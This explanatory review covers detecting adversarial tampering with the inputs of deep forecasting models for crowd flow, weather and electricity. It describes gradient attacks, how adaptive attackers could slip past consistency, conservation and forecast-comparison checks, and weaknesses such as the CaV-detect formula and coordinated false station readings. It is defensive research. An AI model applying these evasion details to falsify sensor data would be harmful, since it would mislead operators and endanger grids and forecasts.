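# Checking the inputs of deep forecasting models for adversarial tampering

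## What is an input validity check, and what is it meant to stop?

Deep forecasting models are neural networks that predict the next values of a series of measurements from the latest ones. For example, they estimate tomorrow's electricity demand from recent meter readings, or road speeds over the next hour from speeds over the last hour. An input validity check is a test that the operator of such a model runs on the measurements before using the forecast. The operator uses the forecast as usual unless the check flags the measurements, in which case a person or a fixed rule decides what to do instead. The check is meant to catch adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to the measurements chosen to push the forecast towards an error that an attacker wants. The forecasting model itself, called the predictor, is not changed.

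NIST (2025), the US standards institute, separates attacks on machine learning by their timing. Poisoning attacks corrupt a model during training, while evasion attacks alter the data that a finished model receives. Input validity checks address only evasion, because a model trained on corrupted data can produce bad forecasts from untampered measurements, and no test of those measurements will reveal the corruption.

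### How a small change moves a forecast

A forecasting model receives a block of recent measurements, called the input window, and predicts values for one or more future time steps. Krishan, Mohapatra and Sengupta (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, trained a neural network to predict one household's power consumption from its past readings. Input windows for a whole city are much larger. Ali, Butt and colleagues (2023), in *Consistent Valid Physically-Realizable Adversarial Attack against Crowd-flow Prediction Models*, used data that divide a city into 32 by 32 regions and count the devices entering and leaving each one every half hour. Each half hour has 2,048 numbers, so a window with the current state and five earlier ones has 12,288.

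During training, an algorithm compares the network's forecasts with what happened next and adjusts the network's weights to shrink the difference. To find the adjustments, it computes a gradient, which lists how fast the error changes as each weight changes. The same calculation can be applied to the inputs while the weights are held fixed. The gradient then shows whether each reading would have to rise or fall to make the forecast worse.

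This matters because small effects add up when they all push the forecast in the same direction. Near any given window, a predictor behaves roughly like a weighted sum of its inputs. Suppose the window holds a week of hourly readings, 168 in all, and a one-unit increase in any reading moves the forecast by 0.05 units, up for some readings and down for others. If every reading is off by one unit in a random direction, most of the effects cancel, and the forecast typically moves by about 0.65 units (0.05 times the square root of 168). If an attacker instead matches the sign of each error to the sign of its effect, nothing cancels and the forecast moves by 8.4 units, thirteen times as far, even though each reading is still off by only one unit.

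Researchers test predictors with a few standard attacks built on this idea:

- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every reading once, by the full permitted amount, in the direction that the gradient gives.
- The basic iterative method (BIM, or i-FGSM in some papers) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each.
- Projected gradient descent (PGD) also repeats the step, with a step size of its own, and each time pulls the result back inside the permitted range.

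The perturbation budget is the amount by which an attacker is allowed to change the input. Most papers cap the change to any single reading, and the cap is easier to judge in physical units. Ali and colleagues divide their counts by 1,000 and test caps from 0.01 to 0.1, so the attacker may add or remove up to 10 devices per region in each half hour under the smallest cap and up to 100 under the largest. Such a change is small in a busy district but could exceed the true count in a quiet one.

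Even a selective attack can do considerable damage. Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues (2026), in *INTARG*, raised the error of power-consumption forecasts by a factor of up to 2.42 while attacking fewer than 10% of time steps. Their attacker had full access to the predictor, and the figure counts only the steps under attack, so the average increase over a whole day would be much smaller. Attackers also don't have to alter the series whose forecast they are targeting. Liu, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, degraded the forecast of one series through sparse changes to the past values of a few others.

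### Where the attacker stands, and what the attacker knows

On the evening of 15 April 2026, the official thermometer at Charles de Gaulle airport, outside Paris, rose from 16.9 to 21.9 °C in 12 minutes while humidity fell abruptly, according to The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets*. The betting site Polymarket was using that station to settle bets on the day's highest temperature. Météo-France, the national weather service, inspected the station and filed a complaint for tampering, but the exact cause was still unconfirmed when *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, 2026) appeared. A similar jump had occurred on 6 April, and Clubic's *L'arnaque la plus improbable de 2026* (2026) adds that other stations recorded nothing similar that evening. Comparing a station's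 reading with those of nearby stations is about the simplest input validity check.

The suspected motive was a bet, and no forecasting model was the target, but anyone who can alter what sensors report is a source-level attacker. A pipeline-level attacker has broken into the forecasting system and can rewrite the finished input window just before the predictor receives it. Ali and colleagues make much the same distinction between a "digital" attacker, who edits the window directly, and a "physical" attacker, who has to place real devices in districts and so can only increase the counts.

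Attackers can also tamper with data on its way from the source to the forecasting pipeline. Ma, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check*, list smart meters, sensors, control-system streams and third-party feeds as places where tampered energy data could enter. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (2025) considers an attacker who alters publicly sourced weather data before it reaches an electricity-demand forecaster, which can affect how a utility restores supply after an outage. For an input check, it matters whether the attacker can change a reading after the operator has received it. An attacker inside the pipeline can do this and give the model a different history for each forecast, while an attacker at the source normally cannot, so a false value stays the same in every input window that includes it.

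Most published attacks assume the attacker has broad access to the model's inputs. Zhang (2026), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph-Based Traffic Forecasting*, argues that an attacker is unlikely to alter 20% of a city's sensor readings, because corrupting a road sensor takes physical or network access to it. Zhang's attacker controls a few sensors, observes only part of the network and aims for a local effect, such as a longer predicted travel time on one corridor.

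Attackers also differ in what they know about the predictor, apart from their position. A white-box attacker knows its weights and can compute gradients directly. A black-box attacker can only send queries and read the answers, but can still estimate gradients from repeated queries, or train a substitute model, compute perturbations on it and try them on the real one. Ma and colleagues regard the black-box case as the realistic one for commercial forecasters such as TimeGPT, which customers reach only through an online interface. If a utility runs an open model on its own machines, an intruder may be able to copy the weights. Zhang sensibly treats white-box results as an upper bound on what a real attacker could do.

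An adaptive attacker also knows the check and designs the perturbation to pass it. NIST includes knowledge of the check in white-box knowledge, but papers on detection often do not. For instance, the "blind" attacker of Ali and colleagues knows every weight of the predictor but does not know that a check exists. A check reported to withstand white-box attacks may therefore never have been tested against an attacker who was trying to get past it.

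### What separates forecasts from images

Much of this vocabulary comes from image classification, where researchers first showed that imperceptible changes to a picture could change the label a neural network gives it. Forecasting differs in several ways, some of which help the defender.

Successive input windows overlap. If each window holds six half-hourly states, five of them also appear in the previous window. A pipeline-level attacker who computes a new perturbation for every forecast will assign two different values to the same half hour, and an operator who kept the earlier window can notice the mismatch. A photograph submitted to a classifier usually has no earlier overlapping input to compare it with.

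The measurements are also linked by physical relations. People who enter one district must have left another, and a traffic jam spreads along connected roads. A perturbation computed from gradients alone doesn't account for these relations. An attacker who does account for them faces a harder problem, but the resulting attack may be less conspicuous. Zhang therefore argues that the usual budget is poorly suited to sensors. A cap on the change to each pixel makes sense when the aim is to keep a human viewer from noticing. A compromised sensor, however, can report any value within its range, and the report avoids standing out by resembling a genuine event, such as a slowdown that builds gradually and affects neighbouring roads too.

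A forecast can be wrong by a harmless amount, such as predicting a speed of 41 km/h instead of 40, whereas a classifier's label is either right or wrong. Whether an attack on a forecast has succeeded therefore depends on how much error the forecast's user can tolerate and where the error falls. In Zhang's experiments, an attack shaped like congestion multiplied the error on the targeted road links several times over but barely changed the average error across the network, so an operator watching only the average would have missed it.

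Finally, a person can check the label on a picture by looking at it, but an operator can't check a forecast of electricity demand until the hour it predicts. By then, the power station has started up or, in the case of a traffic forecast, the traffic has taken another route. If the attacker still controls the sensor, even the later reading can't be relied on to check the forecast. The practical reason for testing the input is that nothing else is available to check when the decision is made.

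### A score, a threshold and two kinds of error

Nearly every check computes a score for how suspicious an input window looks and flags the window if the score passes a threshold. In *Attack Detection using Time Series Foundation Models* (Anand, Nguyen and Pappas, 2026), the score grows with the residual, which is the gap between the reading that arrived and the reading a model predicted. Other checks score similarity, so low values are suspicious.

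Defenders usually set the threshold using only clean data, because they cannot know in advance what an attack will look like. Ma and colleagues first decide what share of clean inputs they are willing to flag by mistake, say 1%. They then score a set of clean windows and set the threshold so that this share is flagged, which would be ten windows out of 1,000. The procedure assumes that later clean data will resemble the sample.

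Two rates describe the result. The false rejection rate (FRR) is the share of clean inputs that the check flags, in other words its false-alarm rate. The false acceptance rate (FAR) is the share of attacked inputs that it lets through. Take an invented month with 10,000 windows, of which an attacker altered 100:

| | Accepted | Flagged | Total | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean windows | 9,801 | 99 | 9,900 | FRR = 99 / 9,900 = 1% |
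| Attacked windows | 20 | 80 | 100 | FAR = 20 / 100 = 20% |
| All windows | 9,821 | 179 | 10,000 | |

The check catches four in five attacked windows and wrongly flags only one clean window in a hundred, but more than half of its flags (99 of 179) are false because clean windows outnumber attacked ones by 99 to 1. If the attacker had altered only 10 windows, the same rates would give about 100 false flags and 8 correct ones.

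The abbreviation FAR has two meanings in this literature. Ali and colleagues use it for the share of attacked inputs that the check misses, as in the table, while Anand and colleagues use it for the false-alarm rate, which would be the 1% in the first row. A "FAR of 1%" therefore means that the check misses very few attacks in one paper, and that it wrongly flags 1% of clean inputs in the other.

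The false rejection rate (FRR) depends only on the check and ordinary data, so operators can measure it on their own data. The false acceptance rate (FAR) also depends on the attack, so it is hard to interpret without knowing which attack was used and whether the attacker adapted to the check. Attackers can also make changes small enough to stay below the check's threshold. For a conventional detector built on an exact model of the plant, Anand and colleagues derive the largest bias that an attacker with full knowledge can introduce while raising the alarm rate by no more than a chosen small amount.

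### What a check needs in order to run

The main alternative to a check is to change how the predictor behaves, either through adversarial training, which adds attacked examples to the training data, or through randomized smoothing, which bases the output on noisy copies of the input. NIST notes that both tend to reduce accuracy on clean data, and Zhang finds that adversarial training protects mainly against the type of attack used in training. A separate check, by contrast, does not change the forecast for any window it accepts.

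A customer of a commercial forecasting service cannot retrain the model, and can run only the checks whose requirements they can meet. Checks fall into three groups according to what they require.

Some checks need only the input. One is CaV-detect, from Ali and colleagues, which compares crowd counts with earlier records and with neighbouring regions. Another is the defence in *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models* (2025), where the defender trains an anomaly detector on clean past observations and uses it to estimate how probable each new input is. The detector of Anand and colleagues also qualifies because, although it contains its own forecaster, it doesn't need access to the internals of the protected system. It takes its expected readings from TimesFM, a time-series foundation model, meaning a large forecasting model pretrained on many series that works on new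 ones without retraining.

Other checks need the predictor's forecasts but not access to its internals. Ma and colleagues feed the predictor several thinned-out versions of the same input window and flag the window if the forecasts disagree. Any operator who can query the predictor can run this check, but it requires extra queries.

The remaining checks use the predictor's internal activations, the intermediate values the network computes between input and forecast. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues measure how conspicuous their attacks are with one such check, which examines how an input lies among its neighbours in the network's internal representation. These checks are not model-agnostic, because they need access to the predictor's internals. An operator who reaches the predictor through an online interface cannot use them, and one who replaces the predictor must recalibrate them.

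Authors sometimes use "model-agnostic" loosely. Zhang calls the defence VetTraffic model-agnostic because it can wrap forecasters of any architecture. But training it involves running attacks through the whole pipeline and passing gradients back through the predictor, so installing it requires the predictor's weights. VetTraffic gives the predictor its suspicion scores as an additional input and does not reject any input windows.

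## How do consistency and conservation checks work on crowd-flow data?

CaV-detect, which Ali and colleagues built for crowd-flow forecasters, flags an input window if it fails either of two tests. The consistency test checks for records that have changed since the operator first received them. The validity test checks for impossible movements, such as more vehicles arriving in a district than left all the districts around it.

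### The Beijing taxi data

The experiments use TaxiBJ, a public dataset made from the GPS tracks of Beijing taxis. For each cell of a 32 by 32 grid, it gives the number of devices that entered (inflow) and left (outflow) in each half hour. Each cell is about a kilometre across. *Deep Spatio-Temporal Residual Networks for Citywide Crowd Flows Prediction* (2016), which introduced one of the forecasters that Ali and colleagues attack, defines both counts from the trajectories in each interval and stores them as two separate grids.

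Ali and colleagues divide the counts by 1,000 and cap the results at 1, so 1,000 and 1,600 devices both become 1. The examples below use unscaled device counts, because the scaling doesn't affect the tests until a count reaches the cap.

One pair of grids is a state, and the detection experiments use windows of six states, or three hours.

### Comparing each window with earlier ones

The forecaster's input window at noon contains the states from 9:30 to 12:00, and its window at 11:30 contained those from 9:00 to 11:30. Both windows include the states from 9:30 to 11:30, and the two copies are identical if nobody has tampered with the data.

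The consistency test keeps the last five windows in memory and compares the new one with each of them. The window from half an hour ago shares five states with the new one, the window from an hour ago shares four, and the oldest shares only one. The inconsistency score, written γc, adds up the absolute differences:

γc = sum over k = 1 to h of | states t−h to t−k in the current window − the same states in the window received k steps ago |

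Here t is the current time step and h is the number of earlier states in a window, so h = 5. That makes 15 comparisons of whole states, or 30,720 pairs of numbers. The window fails if γc is greater than zero, so a difference of one device in one cell is enough to fail it.

A standard gradient attack on the finished window almost always fails this test. Suppose 40 devices entered a cell at 11:00. At 11:30 that record is one step old, and the attack may do the most damage by changing it to 47. At noon the record is two steps old and the forecaster uses it differently, so the attack may now do the most damage by changing it to 33. The stored copy then differs from the new one by 14, and the test flags the window.

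The consistency check shows only whether a record has changed since it arrived, so it misses data falsified at the source. If fake devices or a compromised sensor raise the 11:00 count to 47 before the operator receives it, every window contains the same 47 and the score stays at zero. The temperature jump at Charles de Gaulle airport would have passed, whatever its cause. An attacker inside the pipeline can also learn to keep each false value the same in every window, and attacks built to pass CaV-detect did so in roughly 80 to 100% of cases.

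The consistency test is an integrity check on stored data. It uses no knowledge of crowds, so it would work just as well on overlapping windows of electricity readings. Its reliability depends on where the operator keeps the stored windows, because an attacker who can edit those too can make all the copies match. It also doesn't show which of two conflicting copies is correct. If an attacker rewrites only the noon window and the operator leaves that window in memory, the next five clean windows will conflict with it and fail as well.

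### Comparing each cell with its neighbours

The validity test does use a fact about movement: a device that enters a cell must have left another one. Ali and colleagues take the neighbours of a cell to be all cells within two steps of it, diagonals included. Away from the edge of the grid, that is a block of 5 by 5 cells without its centre, or 24 neighbours. The test has two rules:

- The inflow to a cell cannot exceed the total outflow of its neighbours.
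- The outflow from a cell cannot exceed the total inflow of its neighbours.

The test computes this quickly by sliding two 5 by 5 filters over the grids. One picks out the central cell and the other adds up the 24 cells around it. The inflow score is the cell's inflow minus its neighbours' total outflow, and the outflow score is the cell's outflow minus its neighbours' total inflow. A positive score is a violation, while a negative score is slack, where the neighbours could have supplied or absorbed more devices than they needed to.

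The last step combines the scores. As printed, the formula adds them and then replaces a negative total with zero:

γv = max(0, inflow score + outflow score)

The window fails if γv is greater than zero. An invented cell shows what happens when the formula adds the scores before it cuts off negatives:

| | The cell | Its 24 neighbours | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell's inflow against neighbours' outflow | 14 | 12 | +2 (violation) |
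| Cell's outflow against neighbours' inflow | 6 | 15 | −9 (slack) |
| Sum | 20 | 27 | −7, which becomes 0 |

Fourteen devices entered the cell but only twelve left the cells around it, so at least two arrivals are impossible. The printed formula accepts the cell anyway, because the slack of 9 in the outflow offsets the violation of 2 in the inflow. If the formula set negative terms to zero before adding them, the total would be 2 + 0 = 2 and the test would flag the window.

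As the bottom row of the table shows, adding the scores in the printed version gives the cell's total traffic, in both directions, minus the total traffic of its neighbours. The formula therefore no longer distinguishes arrivals from departures. Someone could relabel departures from the cell as arrivals without changing the score, even though the forecaster would receive very different data.

This is a reading of the formula as printed, and Ali and colleagues do not discuss the point. Their text states the two rules separately, so the order may be an error in the paper but not in their program. They published a journal version in *IEEE Transactions on Intelligent Transportation Systems* in June 2024, but its abstract only repeats the detection result, so it remains unclear which order the experiments used.

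If the sum of two scores is positive, at least one of them must be positive, so the stricter version of the test flags everything the printed version flags and possibly more. An operator who corrects the formula therefore can't assume the published false rejection rate still applies.

Even with the stricter formula, the rules are loose in busy districts. Suppose a cell and all its neighbours each have an inflow and an outflow of 100. The neighbours' total outflow is 2,400, so the cell's inflow could rise to 24 times its true value before it broke a rule. With the smallest budget in the experiments, 10 devices per number, an attacker could raise the inflow to 110 and cut the neighbours' outflow to 2,160, which is still far from a violation. With the largest budget, 100 devices, the attacker could raise the inflow to 200 and cut the neighbours' outflow to zero, which would break the rule. In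 an empty district on the outskirts, a single invented arrival is enough to break it.

CaV-detect also does not compare total inflow with total outflow. Across a closed map the two should be equal, because every move between two cells counts once as an outflow and once as an inflow.

### Results against attackers unaware of the check

Ali and colleagues tested CaV-detect on three forecasters with different structures. The MLP is a plain network with five hidden layers. The TGCN treats the cells as a graph and passes information between connected ones. The STResnet processes the grids much as an image network would. The original STResnet also takes daily and weekly histories, but Ali and colleagues trained it only on half-hourly states so that all three models received the same input.

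The attacker had white-box access to each forecaster, worked inside the pipeline and tried to push the forecast towards a chosen state. Ali and colleagues tested FGSM, i-FGSM and PGD at five perturbation budgets from 0.01 to 0.1, using 500 steps each for i-FGSM and PGD. All three models were vulnerable, and PGD was generally the strongest attack. The STResnet made the best forecasts on clean data but was the most vulnerable to attack.

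Across all three models and all five budgets, CaV-detect caught every attacked window, for a false acceptance rate (FAR) of 0%, and had a false rejection rate (FRR) of at most 0.5%.

The 0% comes from the consistency test alone. That test caught every window attacked by a standard method, so the validity test could not improve the combined figure. This was almost inevitable, because the attacks computed new perturbations for each window, successive windows shared 10,240 numbers, and a single mismatch was enough to flag an attack. The result confirms that standard attacks produce inconsistent inputs from one forecast to the next, but it gives no evidence that CaV-detect can recognise an implausible crowd.

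The validity test's own FAR fell as the budget grew, which fits the arithmetic above, because larger changes are more likely to use up the slack. At the same budget, attacks on the MLP broke the rules less often than attacks on the other two models. Ali and colleagues suspect this is because the MLP responds almost linearly to its input, and they point out that multiplying a valid input by a constant leaves it valid. They did not test this explanation, and it may not apply, because the attacks add a perturbation to the input instead of multiplying it.

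The consistency test could not have raised a false alarm in this experiment, because TaxiBJ is a finished archive and clean windows cut from the same archive always agree where they overlap. Any false rejections must have come from the validity test, which would mean that real taxi data sometimes break its rules. The paper describes the false rejection rate (FRR) as "set to" at most 0.5%, but both tests as printed have a fixed threshold of zero, so there is nothing to adjust. The experiments may have allowed some tolerance that the formulas omit. A rate of 0.5% would mean about one false alarm every four days, since the system makes 48 forecasts a day.

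### When clean data break the rules

Live data is messier than archived data, and late corrections are the most likely cause of false alarms in the consistency test. Suppose some taxis lose their connection and upload their positions an hour late, so at 9:45 the operator revises the 9:00 count from 212 to 215. The windows received at 9:00 and 9:30 contain the old count, while the four received from 10:00 to 11:30 contain the new one. Each of those four disagrees with at least one stored copy, so one harmless correction causes four alarms in a row. The same thing happens when a system fills a gap with an estimate and later replaces it with the real count.

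An operator could deal with this by logging each authorised correction and updating the stored windows to match. An attacker could then exploit the correction process, so it would need its own protection. Allowing small differences would be simpler, but the test would lose its main strength, which is having no threshold for an attacker to stay under.

Ali and colleagues define inflow as counting only devices that arrive from neighbouring cells, so the validity rules hold by definition. Counts made from real trajectories can depart from that definition at the edge of the map. If a motorway enters the grid at a corner cell, its vehicles arrive from outside the grid, where nobody records an outflow. A corner cell also has only 8 neighbours instead of 24, and most other border cells have 14. If 60 vehicles enter the corner cell and its 8 neighbours have a total outflow of 45, inflow exceeds outflow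 by 15 and breaks the inflow rule, even though nobody has tampered with the data.

Skipping the edge would avoid these alarms, but the test would then ignore 240 of the 1,024 cells, almost a quarter of the map, because only the inner 28 by 28 cells have a full set of neighbours. Ali and colleagues do not specify how their filter treats the border.

Fast vehicles cause a similar problem. A taxi at 60 km/h covers three kilometres in three minutes. If it loses its GPS signal for that long, in a tunnel for instance, its next recorded position may be three cells away, outside the two-cell neighbourhood, so its arrival has no matching departure among the neighbours. In a busy district, the neighbours record enough other departures for the rule to hold anyway. On the outskirts at four in the morning, the taxi can be the only vehicle in the area, and the rule then fails by 1.

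The duration of such a false alarm depends on which states the operator tests. The formula appears to apply to every state in the window, and each state stays there for six forecasts, so a single odd reading would cause six consecutive alarms. Even with a low FRR, the operator may therefore see occasional runs of false alarms instead of isolated ones.

Capping the counts does not cause false alarms. Suppose a cell's inflow is no more than its neighbours' total outflow, as the inflow rule requires, and the system then caps all counts at 1,000. If any neighbour's outflow is 1,000 or more, the neighbours' capped outflows add up to at least 1,000, and the cell's capped inflow cannot exceed that. If every neighbour's outflow is below 1,000, their total is unchanged, and capping can only lower the cell's inflow. The rule holds in both cases, and the same argument covers outflow.

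The cap can, however, hide a real violation. An inflow of 1,500 is impossible when the neighbouring cells have a total outflow of 1,200, but if one neighbour accounts for all 1,200, a cap of 1,000 reduces both figures to 1,000 and the data pass the check. The cap could cause false alarms only if it varied from place to place. For example, if 900 devices moved from one cell to the next and the first cell's counter could register no more than 500, the records would show 400 arrivals with no matching departures.

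### Conservation when most streets have no sensor

TaxiBJ has counts for every cell, but few sensor networks are that complete. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (Mogollon Gutierrez, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2026) uses Melbourne's pedestrian counters, which cover only 1.18% of the city's walkable street segments. Its digital twin is a model that estimates the flow on every street and updates the estimate whenever new counts arrive.

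The twin applies a stricter law than CaV-detect. At each junction, the number of people arriving minus the number leaving must equal the number who disappeared there, for example into a shop or a railway station. (The number is negative if more people came out than went in.) The twin learns how large these sources and sinks normally are and limits them to that range. Without these limits the law would be useless, because an unseen source or sink could explain any false count.

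The conservation law also lets the check cover streets without sensors. At a hypothetical junction, 300 people an hour arrive from the west, 180 leave to the north, and the shops absorb at most 40. The street to the east has no counter, but it must carry between 80 and 120 people an hour. If an attacker raises the western count to 500, that range becomes 280 to 320. The false flow must then continue past the next junction or be absorbed there, so it may eventually contradict another counter or require a place that absorbs an implausible number of people.

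Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues combine two measures into one score. The first is how far the new counts are from the twin's prediction, relative to the usual error. The second is how badly the estimated flows violate conservation at the junctions. A weight sets the influence of the second measure, and setting it to zero leaves an ordinary prediction-error detector.

The conservation check helps distinguish an attack from an unusual but genuine event. A festival crowd can be far larger than the model predicted, but the people still arrive and leave along streets. If an attacker replays last week's counts from one sensor, the numbers look normal for that sensor but may not fit today's flows around it.

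The attackers in this study can alter the counts from a limited number of sensors, either in the field network or where the city's system receives the data. They give each altered count a single false value, so CaV-detect's consistency test would not detect the change. Each false count must be a whole number within the sensor's range. The most dangerous attack coordinates several sensors so that their false counts fit a single imaginary flow of people.

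Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues measure the conservation law's contribution with an attack margin, the share by which the law reduces the largest distortion an attacker can cause in the estimated flows. The attacker knows the whole system and computes gradients through it, so the test is much harder than the one that produced CaV-detect's 0%. On six years of Melbourne data, the margin reached 0.54 when the attacker controlled one counter, meaning the law cut the largest possible distortion by 54%. The margin fell to 0.19 when the attacker controlled a third of the counters, presumably because fewer uncompromised counters were left whose readings could conflict with the false flow.

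In a further experiment, Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues replaced the street map with a graph that linked places by distance, and the margin dropped to 0.09. They conclude that the benefit comes from the conservation law and not merely from comparing nearby places.

Many road-traffic forecasters work with speeds, which are not conserved. If cars on one road are moving at 40 km/h, no physical law determines the speed on the next. The detector in Zhang's VetTraffic defence therefore has to learn from examples how much disagreement between neighbouring sensors is suspicious. It compares each reading with upstream and downstream averages and looks for abrupt changes over time. Zhang's congestion-shaped attack is designed to keep these differences and changes small, which it can do without violating any physical law.

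Neither of these 2026 studies builds on CaV-detect's rules. Zhang writes that detection defences appear "only in other domains", meaning graph data and images, although CaV-detect had checked the inputs of crowd-flow forecasters three years earlier. Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues believe that flow conservation had not been used before in pedestrian sensing. The twin is harder to adopt than CaV-detect because an operator has to train it on the local street network and calibrate its alarm threshold on a period without attacks. An attacker who already has access to the archive can corrupt that calibration before the detector runs.

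## Which physical checks do weather services and power grids already run, and what can they not see?

Weather services and grid operators began screening incoming data for errors long before anyone attacked a neural network, because thermometers break and transmissions fail. The same screening can stop a crude attack, but an attacker, unlike a broken thermometer, can choose errors that pass it.

### From a weather station to the input window

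To produce global forecasts, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) merges reports from land stations, ships, buoys, aircraft, balloons and satellites into one estimate of the atmosphere on a regular grid. Meteorologists call this data assimilation. Each round starts with a short forecast made from the previous estimate, and corrects this forecast, called the background, towards the new reports.

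Most deep weather models start from such a grid, according to *Explainability and Adversarial Vulnerability in AI-Based Weather Forecasting Systems* (Mahendran, Schmidt and Benn-Maksimovic, 2026), a white paper in ECMWF's library. A weather centre has therefore already screened the reports used to build the predictor's input window.

ECMWF's *IFS Documentation* (2026), the manual for the system that went into operation in May 2026, describes the screening. ECMWF starts with simple checks of a report's format, its position and whether its values lie within climatological limits. It then consults a blocklist, which includes stations whose recent reports were unusually noisy or biased compared with its own forecasts. Next it compares each remaining value with the background. Finally it removes duplicates and thins data where they are dense. HIRLAM, another European forecasting system, follows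 a similar sequence.

ECMWF keeps only about a tenth of the data after screening. It discards much of the satellite data because they are redundant or affected by cloud, not because it suspects an error, so the roughly 90% it discards is not a false rejection rate (FRR). It keeps about 40% of conventional observations, such as those from stations and balloons.

A separate system checks for problems over longer periods. According to *Automatic checking of observations at ECMWF* (2014), it has alerted staff to sudden changes in the quality or availability of satellite data since 2008, and ECMWF later extended it to in situ measurements.

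### Comparing a report with a forecast

Checking an observation against the background forecast requires a rule for how large a difference is suspicious, since both contain errors. If those errors are independent, with standard deviation σb for the forecast and σo for the observation, the difference has standard deviation √(σb² + σo²).

ECMWF estimates the temperature two metres above the ground in a separate, fairly simple calculation. The data-assimilation volume of ECMWF's *IFS Documentation* sets the standard deviation of the forecast error to 1.5 °C and that of the observation error to 2 °C, so the difference between a reading and the forecast has a standard deviation of 2.5 °C. ECMWF rejects a reading that differs from the forecast by more than three times that, or 7.5 °C. It also requires relative humidity to be between 2 and 100% and the temperature to be above the dew point.

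These limits would probably not have caught a 5 °C jump like the one at Charles de Gaulle airport. If the forecast had matched the reading before the jump, the reading after it would have been only two standard deviations from the forecast.

However, an accepted reading adjusts the forecast rather than replacing it. ECMWF combines the forecast with up to 50 nearby readings, weighting them by their expected errors. If n stations are so close together that the forecast has the same error at all of them, each station's reading has a weight of σb² / (nσb² + σo²), where σb and σo are the standard deviations of the forecast and reading errors. The table shows the results for readings that are 5 °C too high, assuming that the forecast is correct and the untampered stations agree with it.

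| Stations nearby | Stations reading 5 °C too high | Error in the estimated temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.8 °C |
| 10 | 1 | 0.4 °C |
| 10 | 10 | 4.2 °C |

The check accepts a single false reading, but correct readings from neighbouring stations reduce its effect. If an attacker controls all ten stations, there are no correct readings to offset the false ones. The check still accepts all ten because it compares each reading with the forecast separately.

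### Comparing a report with its neighbours

ECMWF also uses variational quality control in its main calculation, which covers the whole depth of the atmosphere. The system forms a preliminary estimate from all the reports and gives less weight to any that differ from it. It recalculates the weights as the estimate improves, so a report can regain weight if the surrounding data are consistent with it. ECMWF marks a report as rejected if the calculated probability that it contains a gross error exceeds 75%, although the report still keeps a weight below 25%.

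ECMWF describes this as "a type of buddy check", meaning a comparison with neighbours. It supplements the comparison with the forecast (Holm, 2014, *Variational Quality Control*, ECMWF training lecture).

ECMWF used to apply much stricter limits when comparing observations with the forecast, and storm Martin shows why it relaxed them. When the storm reached the French coast on 27 December 1999, the forecast had it too weak and in the wrong place. *Huber norm quality control in the IFS* (Tavolato and Isaksen, 2010) examined a later reconstruction of that day's weather that used the old limits. The check rejected most of the pressure reports near the storm's centre, including the lowest, 963.5 hPa. A separate analysis by hand found that all the French reports were correct, so the check had rejected the best evidence of the storm because the forecast was wrong.

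In September 2009 ECMWF adopted a method that reduces the weight of outlying reports more gradually, which made it safe to raise the rejection limit from about 5 standard deviations to typically 15. The current manual gives a limit of 18 for SYNOP reports, the standard messages from surface stations. It also lists limits of 5 for temperature and 6 for surface pressure, presumably for data that do not use the newer method.

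Under the new method, several outlying reports that agree with each other gain weight as the estimate moves towards them. This helps when the forecast has missed a real storm, but it also lets an attacker who controls several neighbouring stations make their false reports support each other. Stricter limits would hinder this attacker but would also reject more reports of real storms.

### Checks that link two quantities

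Some checks use one variable to test another. ECMWF accepts station reports of snow up to 140 cm deep when the forecast temperature is below 8 °C, but only up to 70 cm when it is warmer. It also ignores any correction that would add more than 160 − 16T millimetres of snow at a temperature of T °C. This limit is 80 mm at 5 °C and zero at 10 °C.

The temperature in this rule comes from the forecast, so an attacker gains little by falsifying a station's snow depth and temperature readings together. If the rule used the station's own temperature, the two false readings could be consistent with each other and pass the check.

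Weather services can also check the temperatures that balloons report. Warm air takes up more room than cold air, so the vertical distance between two pressure levels, called the thickness, depends on the average temperature between them. Between 1,000 and 500 hPa, each extra degree adds about 20 metres. COSMO, a regional weather model that several European services share, uses this relation to convert a balloon's temperature differences from the forecast into a difference in thickness. In the lower atmosphere, the documented limit on that difference is equivalent to an average temperature error of about 3.5 °C.

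This catches errors that are all in the same direction. If a balloon reads 4 °C too warm at every level, the average error is also 4 °C and the layer fails the check, even if the limit for individual readings is looser. But if the errors alternate between +4 and −4 °C, they roughly cancel and the thickness looks normal, so the checks on individual readings would have to catch them.

### What the ECMWF library study recommends

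In a white paper for a European Union programme, Mahendran and colleagues at the IT company Eviden ask how well an AI weather model would stand up to a deliberate attacker. Two ECMWF employees reviewed the paper, but the views are the writers' own.

They know of no adversarial attack on an operational AI weather model, and they expect one would take considerable expertise and effort. It would usually also require a breach of hardware, transmissions or software. They consider attacks on a finished model's inputs more serious than poisoning, because the training data are mostly well-documented historical records in which changes would be easy to spot.

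In their white paper, Mahendran and colleagues recommend monitoring the model's inputs, among other defences. The operator can compare the whole input with earlier states of the atmosphere, and each station with other stations and with the global picture. The operator can also use statistical tests to look for outliers and shifts in the distribution of the data. Mahendran and colleagues concede that an attacker may get past all these checks. They cite *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025), which describes an attack on Google's GenCast model that stayed within the expected noise of the observations. They argue that monitoring is still worthwhile because it narrows the attacker's choices. This is plausible, but they report no experiment that measures how much it does so.

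They are doubtful about adversarial training. Small differences in the atmosphere can decide whether a storm develops, so a model that learns to ignore small differences in its input may also miss real storms. Their conclusion mainly emphasizes securing the data sources, through measures such as access control and encryption.

Secure sources matter even more because ECMWF checks individual reports before it builds the grid. Those checks would miss a pipeline-level attacker who edits the finished grid, so the grid itself would need testing. ECMWF is also working on models that predict directly from observations, without data assimilation. Such a model would need a separate check that compares observations with forecasts and neighbouring observations, because assimilation would no longer do this.

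### The residual test in a power grid

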